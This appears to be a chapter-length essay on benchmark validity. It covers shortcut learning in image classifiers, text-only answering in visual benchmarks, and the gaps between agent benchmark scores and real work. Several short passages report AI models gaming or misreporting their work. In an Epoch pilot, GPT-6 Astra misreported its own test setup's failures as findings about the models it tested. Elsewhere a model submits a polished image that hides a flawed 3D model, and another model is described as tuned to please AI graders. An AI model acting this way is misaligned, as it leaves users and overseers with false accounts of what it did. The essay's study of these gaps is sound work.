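His best evidence comes from a dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) picked 1,000 classes that are not in ImageNet and collected 1,000 web images for each by matching captions to class definitions, without having anyone check the labels. They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on these images, with the same tuning budget for each.

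The best design reached about 60% accuracy on ImageNot, compared with 85% on ImageNet. Yet the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements over AlexNet, the oldest of the nine, were also nearly proportional across the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, they would probably have judged the same designs to be advances.

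Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while rankings survive. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each model has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

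Two models that score 80% and 70% on a test with $\sigma = 1$ would score about 69% and 57% on a second test whose images are harder by 0.5 on average. Both scores drop, the better model's drops less, and the order stays the same, much as on ImageNetV2. The calculation is only an illustration, and it depends on the assumption that the same images are hard for every model. If one model has been trained on fungi and another has not, a single number for skill cannot describe them both.

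ImageNot keeps this assumption plausible by training every design on the same images. It therefore supports a claim about designs. People who download a finished model choose among models trained on different data, so the assumption may not hold in that comparison.

### Where the rankings fail

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compares 46 already trained models on nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images in total. The tasks include identifying plants in herbarium collections and animals in photographs from automatic camera traps. Stevens left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it for each task. The main score, macro-F1, gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

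ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the models' BioBench scores. Stevens calculated that when two models both scored above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher ImageNet score did worse on BioBench about 30% of the time. Picking the better model by coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Fungi score | Camera-trap score | BioBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
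| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 | 43.5 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 34.2 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 36.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 24.7 | 41.7 |
| BioTrove | 45.3 | 41.6 | 11.1 | 31.4 |

Someone building a mushroom guide who picked the model with the best ImageNet score would choose SigLIP 2. But BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of living things, does much better on fungi. BioTrove also does slightly better than SigLIP 2, even though it gets fewer than half of the ImageNet images right. Among the leading models of each family, however, SigLIP 2 has the highest average across all nine tasks.

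The 30% figure needs a correction. Two models form a misranked pair if one is better on ImageNet and the other on BioBench. Kendall's correlation $\tau_K$ depends directly on the number of such pairs. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $M$ are misranked, with no ties, then

$$\tau_K = \frac{C - M}{C + M}, \qquad \text{so the misranked share is} \qquad \frac{M}{C + M} = \frac{1 - \tau_K}{2}.$$

Stevens used this formula with Spearman's correlation $\rho$, which instead measures how far each model moves between the two rankings. The result can differ considerably from the share of misranked pairs. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one test and 2, 1, 4, 3 on the other. Two of the six pairs are misranked, or 33%, but Spearman's correlation is 0.6, for which the formula gives 20%.

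The same thing happens with real models. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) reports both correlations and the number of misranked pairs for 16 vision models. In one comparison, 31 of the 120 pairs (26%) are misranked. Kendall's correlation gives exactly that share, while Spearman's would give 17%.

The true share of misranked pairs on BioBench is therefore probably higher than 30%. The 30% figure comes from a Spearman correlation of 0.42. If the two sets of scores roughly followed a joint normal distribution, that correlation would mean that about 36% of pairs are misranked. Finding the exact share would require counting the misranked pairs.

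The paper is also inconsistent about the correlation. Its introduction gives 0.55 for all 46 models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet, but a later passage reports a fall from 0.82 to 0.55 at the same threshold. A third figure, below 0.25, is for three individual tasks, so it need not conflict with the others. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.42 runs from 0.15 to 0.65, so the relationship could be weak or fairly strong.

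ImageNet rankings should carry over somewhat less well among the top models, because small differences are easier to reverse than large ones. ImageNot's nine designs ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, which made them easier to rank. Stevens notes that BioBench may also underestimate models that would improve with full retraining on a task. Hardt's essay recommends training every model further on the same task data, because otherwise a worse model can score higher by having been trained on more relevant material. That would compare designs more fairly, but an ecologist who needs a model today may prefer one already trained on images of fungi.

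### Classifiers in use

*Beyond Benchmarks*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that image classifiers companies use for online safety and content moderation also often fall short of their benchmark results. It attributes this partly to many special cases, each of them rare. It gives no failure rates, so it is weak evidence of how large the shortfall is.

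A long tail of rare cases can add up to many errors. Suppose there are 200 kinds of special case, and each makes up one image in 2,000. A classifier that fails on one kind loses only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, but one that fails on all of them misclassifies a tenth of the images. If the test set leaves these cases out, the score will not reflect these errors.

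## Can a model score well for the wrong reasons?

If most photographs of cows show grass, a model can label them correctly by detecting the grass. Grass is then a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer on the test images but is not part of the task.

A model can come to score well for the wrong reasons without anyone intending it. A neural network starts with random settings, and training adjusts them to reduce its errors on labelled images. The label "cow" does not indicate which pixels are the cow. Any cue that tends to appear with the label helps reduce errors, so training strengthens the network's use of it, and a large patch of green grass may be easier to learn than the shape of an animal. Once the network labels most cows correctly from the grass, few errors remain to make it learn what the animal looks like. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so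 the cue works on them too.

A hypothetical test has 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels. In 95% of each set, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The backgrounds are swapped in the other 5%. One rule classifies each picture by the animal and is wrong 4% of the time on either background. The other uses only the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel".

| Rule | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy on cows on a beach |
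|---|---|---|
| Look at the animal | 96% | 96% |
| Look at the ground | 95% | 0% |

With 1,000 images, each score has a margin of error of more than a point, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two rules. A bigger test would narrow the margin, but the better rule still might not score higher. The ground rule's accuracy is the share of animals on their usual ground, so it would have the higher score if that share were 97%.

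Someone who sorted the pictures by background would see the difference, because the ground rule misclassifies all 50 pictures with the unusual ground, while the animal rule misclassifies only about two. But they would first have to suspect the background, and they would need enough unusual pictures. An ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so only two or three would be unusual at this rate.

### Swapped backgrounds

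Real networks combine many cues, so researchers try to measure how much each one contributes. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and fish. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, taken either from the same broad class or from a random one. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste damage, so the difference in accuracy comes from the background. Models trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds.

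Networks trained on backgrounds alone got roughly 40% to 50% of the answers right, compared with 11% for random guessing. For 87.5% of the cut-out objects, at least one background made a model name the background's class instead of the object's. That is a worst case, since the team searched for the most misleading backgrounds. Encouragingly, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were misled less by mismatched backgrounds, even though they were better at guessing from the background alone.

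Mismatched backgrounds still cause errors in more recent models. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds whose original objects they had erased. They then measured how unrelated each object was to the background's original class. A classifier stores a list of numbers $u_i$ for each class $i$, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is

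$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\| \, \|u_j\|},$$

which the team rescaled and averaged over ten classifiers. The accuracy of all 35 models they tested fell as this distance grew, by 9 to 19 points between the most and least related pairs. With the object erased, six representative models still named it in 13.3% of the pictures, when a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

The smooth decline depends partly on how the team measured distance. When they used the WordNet hierarchy instead, the curve had a different shape. On some backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance. A network can also detect the object and still give the wrong answer. In one network that processes an image as a grid of patches, many patches sometimes indicated the right object while the final answer was wrong. Re-ranking the answers using those patches raised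 accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images the team analysed.

### Chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

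Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. In the full data, 91.5% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the other X-rays came from NIH. The rule is right when the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and it has to toss a coin when both are from the same hospital:

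$$\text{AUC} = 0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.857.$$

Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 for this rule on their test patients. Another network they trained recognised 99.95% of NIH's X-rays as coming from NIH, so a network could easily apply the rule. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 overall, but 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, about what networks trained on one hospital achieved. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

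A controlled experiment supports this explanation. The team built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. A roughly tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals raised the score on new patients from those hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

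Two years later, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. Every consistent difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly, so even sorting the test images would not have exposed a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance at other hospitals. The team also found that swapping the small markers for the left and right sides of the body between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size.

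Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at any hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that relies on sex will also pass the test at the second one.

### CounterAnimal

Many later image models learn from web pictures and their captions rather than ImageNet's labels. The best-known family, CLIP, classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo". *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these models also rely on backgrounds. Its dataset, CounterAnimal, contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of wild animal, with each kind shown in an "easy" and a "hard" setting. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

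The team used that model to choose the settings, keeping those where its accuracy differed most, so its average drop of 30 points is partly a result of the selection. The other CLIP models in the main comparison, which dropped by 9 to 24 points, are better evidence. Larger models tended to drop less, but more training data did not reliably help. Models trained on ImageNet also dropped less, but the team had chosen the settings to target CLIP's weaknesses rather than those of ImageNet models.

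Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether backgrounds cause the drop. They masked parts of each picture to find which region a CLIP model's answer depended on. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background accounted for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. By these figures, background errors make up about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of its errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The hard pictures also differed from the easy ones in pose and scale.

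This method probably undercounts the background's influence. When a model is choosing between "brown bear" and "polar bear", grass in the background can decide the answer even if the bear's pixels contribute most to it. Agarwal and colleagues' other experiment suggests a larger effect. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings each, and the same model lost 24 points on average. Some classes lost almost nothing, and others lost more than 50 points. The editing itself may have caused part of the loss.

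Multimodal language models have similar problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading association from real mistakes by GPT-4o and built multiple-choice questions around them. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. A benchmark made from one model's failures will look hard, so the low score is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in use. Further training on examples of misleading associations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement apparently extended to kinds that the model had not trained on.

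### Cropping out the scene

Another test uses ReImageNet's boxes around objects to cut away the scene before classifying the image. Volkov and colleagues made 96,051 tight crops, one for each box, covering 33% of the original image on average. They also made 38,628 wider crops, covering 82% on average, by expanding each as far as possible without touching another labelled object. The table compares accuracy on both kinds of crop with accuracy on whole images, which was 91.4% for EVA-02 and 75.4% for Gemma 4, an open multimodal model from Google.

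| What the model sees | EVA-02 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tight crop of every object | −33.5 points | −15.7 points |
| Tight crop of the largest object only | −10.8 points | −5.6 points |
| Wider crop with a single object | −13.6 points | −9.6 points |

On tight crops of every object, Gemma 4 scores slightly higher, at 59.7% against 58.0%. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet's labels depend more on the scene.

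But tight crops are also small. Many contain an object that filled only a corner of the photograph, and enlarging it gives the model a blurred picture of a kind that ImageNet training rarely includes. Volkov and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason for EVA-02's large drop. The scoring also changes, because any labelled object counts as a correct answer for a whole image, but only the object inside the box counts for a crop.

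In the other two rows, EVA-02's loss shrinks by two thirds when only the largest object counts, even though the crops still remove the surroundings. Missing context also can't explain why it loses more on the wider crops, which keep most of the scene, than on tight crops of the largest objects. A cleaner test would keep each object at the same size and resolution and blank out everything else. Bersch and colleagues come closer to this by showing objects on black, white or noise backgrounds, where accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original images.

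### Answering without the image

Multimodal models can also find shortcuts in the wording of a question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts how researchers rebalanced a popular set of visual questions in 2017 because models could answer many of them from the text alone.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures, and did not tell them that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and they often described the absent pictures in detail. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess. This is the usual way to find questions that need no picture, so it probably misses some.

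The 70% to 80% figure includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its score. But each question has up to five options, and guessing among five gives 20%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves

$$\frac{43.8 - 20}{61.5 - 20} \approx 57\%.$$

More than half of the model's advantage over guessing is therefore available without seeing anything.

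ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot accept images and trained it on the benchmark's public questions and answers. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA therefore does not show that a model can read an X-ray.

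To repair such benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of MicroVQA, on which GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%. That score doesn't measure how well the model interprets images. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, of the questions by luck. In the remaining questions, the text suggests a wrong answer, which helps explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than chance. The team says that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and that it does not claim models never use images.

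*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) compared models trained on visual questions with the real pictures to models trained on the same questions without any pictures. When tested with pictures, the second group improved 57% as much as the first. A model may therefore score better on a visual benchmark after training while having learned little from images.

Benchmark makers can avoid much of this. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks and 6.6% without the visual input. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes that, before releasing a benchmark, its makers train a text-only model on some of the test questions and see how well it answers the rest. Such training raised the text-only score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions. It helped little on the college-level benchmark MMMU, although GPT-4o could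 answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Those answers may come more from general knowledge than from patterns in the benchmark.

### Same score, different behaviour

Even when nobody has identified a shortcut, a test score doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The two cow rules are an extreme case. In practice, such models can result from changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting settings.

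Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) describes image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training and scored practically the same on ImageNet's validation images. The team then stress-tested them on deliberately degraded images, which the standard test leaves out. On some of these stress tests, scores varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on the standard images. Models first trained on 300 million other images showed a similar pattern.

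In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) studied ten small networks that read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, Le and Cao then tried to prove, on 100 images, that no change smaller than a tiny fixed limit could alter the network's answer. They succeeded for 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

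The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy, which made the accuracies nearly equal by design. They also gave the proof software five minutes per image, so a proof can fail because the software ran out of time, not because the network is fragile. Still, accuracy did not indicate which networks would do well.

A stress test can settle such questions if it contains images on which the candidate models disagree. A single photograph of a cow on a beach would nearly always distinguish the two rules in the example. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formally describes the smallest test that can decide between two candidates. With image classifiers, it is hard to know which differences to look for.

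### When is context fair evidence?

People use context too, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. ReImageNet's annotators relied on it to tell sunscreen from body paint. Ignoring the background can also lower accuracy. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds was more reliable when backgrounds changed, but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Probability theory gives one way to tell fair use of the background from overuse. In the cow example, grass favours "cow" over "camel" by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If the animal is too blurred to identify, a model should answer "cow" for grass and will be right 95% of the time. Suppose instead that the animal is clear and its shape favours "cow" by 1,000 to 1. If shape and background are independent sources of evidence, a sandy background reduces the odds to $1{,}000/19$, or about 53 to 1, and the answer should still be "cow". If changing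 only the background behind a clearly visible object changes a model's answer, the model is giving the background too much weight. Swapped-background experiments test for this directly, as long as the pasted objects are easy to recognise.

The odds of 19 to 1 also come from one collection of photographs, and they would be wrong for photographs taken on a beach. Context is safer evidence when there is a reason to expect the same link wherever people will use the model. Hen-of-the-woods usually grows at the base of oaks because it feeds on them, so a mushroom guide can take the tree into account. A wicker basket would be a poor reason to call a mushroom edible, even if most training pictures of hen-of-the-woods happened to show one.

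Some cues reliably predict the correct label but don't help the person using the classifier. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (Mitchell, 2024) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours. Doctors presumably measure the growths that already worry them, so the ruler may well predict cancer in any clinic. But it doesn't help a patient decide whether to see a doctor. The hospital cue in the pneumonia study has the same weakness. Pneumonia was more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays, but that doesn't help a doctor there decide which patients have it.

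## Do benchmarks for language models and agents have the same gap?

A language model can answer a chemistry question, fix a bug or plan an experiment. When it works as an agent, it takes many steps on its own and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers also use benchmarks to compare these systems, and a high score shows that a model has solved a task only if the same four conditions hold: the answer key is right, the test resembles real use, the model's reasons also hold in real use, and people can tolerate its remaining errors.

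### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In a round in October 2026, it tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by hand against the requirements it sets for its own staff. A model's score is the share of requirements it meets, and Epoch would hand over a task only if the model scored 100%. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

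*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) followed in November with tests of six models, including the successors of those two. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

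A single number can hide differences between kinds of work. In the previous generation of models, GPT-6 Astra has a higher overall index than Fable 5.1, 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The tasks also differ from most benchmark questions because a model has to find the relevant context and decide what matters. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark that supplies a finished experiment and asks for an analysis would not reveal this weakness. Such a benchmark does not meet the condition that a test should resemble real use.

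The remaining errors are also too serious. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would reject or send back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. Even a much higher average would leave plenty of work for people. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but it meets all 20 requirements in only

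$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of its attempts.

No model passed any task, but Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes models look less useful than they are. The 17-point gap may also depend heavily on what Epoch's employees happen to do, since there are so few tasks and they all come from one organisation.

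### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each one, a model writes a patch, a code change meant to fix the problem, and automated tests determine whether it counts as correct. In real projects, however, maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the project's code.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

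Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also showed them 47 patches by people that the projects had actually merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of attempts that maintainers would merge}}{0.68}.$$

The five models made 475 attempts at 95 problems, and about 56% passed the tests. Before the adjustment, the merge rate was 34.9 points lower on average, or about 21%. The adjustment divides this rate by 0.68, which raises it to about 31% and leaves a gap of roughly 25 points, close to METR's own figure of 24.2. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

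The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the true merge rate is lower. But if maintainers accepted some old patches because they recognised them, the human baseline is too high and the models' adjusted rate is too low.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the program. In these cases the answer key was wrong, as it is for ImageNet's mislabelled pictures. Maintainers rejected other patches because the code was verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, which the tests do not check.

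Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. But when METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one of the problems.

METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the style faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the merge rates may be out of date. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the study is weak evidence about large projects. An earlier METR comparison used changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only one model and 18 tasks, and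 METR's own staff reviewed the code.

The gap may also be growing, but the evidence for this is weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### When another model does the grading

Human reviewers are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to grade the work instead. The Remote Labor Index shows how inaccurate those grades can be. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People at the Center for AI Safety compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

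The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. AI judges gave much higher scores than human judges did. Human judges gave GPT-5.5 6.3% and Opus 4.8 8.3%, while the AI judges' scores were almost three times as high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times as high for Opus 4.8. The AI judges still ranked the models correctly, much as ImageNet's rankings mostly hold despite its labelling errors.

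In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was flawed. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to notice the flaws. The picture is a shortcut because it can earn a good grade without the work the client is paying for, so the condition on reasons fails. If the judge accepts the picture, the answer key fails as well.

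GPT-6.2 Astra may have a similar tendency. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is his impression, not a measurement.

### The same model in two test setups

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the test and determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. Image classifiers have a milder version of this problem. GPT-4o scored five points higher on ImageNet when it could choose from a list of class names than when it answered freely.

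ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra with those that Mowshowitz quotes for the 6.2 models.

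| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, best score | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, best score | 70.3% | 100.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Sol, a cheaper model, by 15.4 points in the standard setup but by only 1.8 in the adapted one. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the standard setup but almost nothing in the adapted one.

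OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about the setup for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technology around it. ARC Prize replied that comparisons between companies need a common setup without special settings.

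Both are right, because the two setups measure different things. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard score is for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapted score is a better guide for someone who will use OpenAI's features. Using either score for the other purpose breaks the condition that the test should resemble real use. Even the 100% score covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not take success on them as proof of general intelligence.

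Product announcements often compare models tested under different conditions. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. The models ran at different reasoning settings, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. If Fable averaged 50% on the other 113, including the missing tasks could raise or lower its score by up to 3.7 points.

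### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. If it has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and gets a share $p$ of unfamiliar ones right, its expected score is

$$c + (1 - c)p.$$

A model that gets 60% of unfamiliar questions right and has memorised a fifth of the test would score 68%. Memorisation is another shortcut, and it fails the condition on reasons because a new question has no stored answer. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to memorisation because its reported problems and their accepted fixes come from public projects.

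Benchmark makers can keep their questions secret, or write new ones in the same way and see whether scores drop, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. But secrecy does not stop a company from training on similar tasks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The student's new skill is real, but the score becomes a weaker measure of anything outside the exam.

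### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it names. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is often described as a test of PhD-level science. Its questions are self-contained, but a scientist also has to choose a problem and run experiments. OpenAI's GDPval has an even more ambitious name. Its tasks come from many kinds of office work, but a model receives the documents it needs and usually returns a single document. Treating a high score on either test as evidence that a model can do the whole job fails the condition on real use.

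*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, examined how common such problems are. Its team of 29 experts recorded what each of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored the answers. Nearly half gave no justification of their validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. On a 200-question test, a score near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a small lead may be due to chance.

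Neither a missing justification nor a weak one settles whether a benchmark is valid. Judging validity requires a closer look at each test, which is not always possible. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### What scores do predict

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, defends benchmarks on Epoch's podcast. He argues that a model that does well on GPQA will also do well on similar self-contained science questions, unless someone has cheated by training it on the test. He reads GDPval the same way. In his experience, models have become much better over the past year at writing expert reports that would take him less than a day. He also thinks a benchmark is useful even when models already score 100% on it, because it replaces a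 vague impression of progress with a definite fact.

His colleague Tom Adamczewski accepts most of this but finds it hard to say which tasks are similar enough to those in a benchmark. He says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer GPQA's questions to affect the economy much more than such models did. He thinks long, complicated work may be inherently difficult to fit into a test.

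Narrow tests can also help explain failures at real work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that models have largely mastered the older reasoning tests, which use short text problems with easily graded answers. But when an agent fails at a long project, a harder reasoning test can help show whether the cause was a problem it could not reason through. A score on the whole project would not separate that from other causes.

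The case for reading a score literally is strongest when a task defines success precisely. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Adamczewski helped build, an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, so it can try any input and see the correct output. Models have recreated a text-formatting program whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

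The working copy defines correct output for MirrorCode, as the two properties do for sorting. Epoch's employees have no such program for deciding whether a chart is clear.

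## Why is it hard to write down what correct classification is?

A programmer can write a rule for whether a list is sorted, but nobody can write one for whether an image shows a whippet, because people recognise whippets without knowing how they do it. This is largely why programmers use machine learning for vision.

The lack of a written rule for correct classification causes trouble when safety matters. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, assumes that engineers first write down everything the software must do and then check the software against that description. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated the share of the standard's recommended checks that would still work in two situations, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones.

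| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Nobody can interpret most neural networks, but nearly all the testing methods would still apply to one if it had a specification.

### What is a pedestrian?

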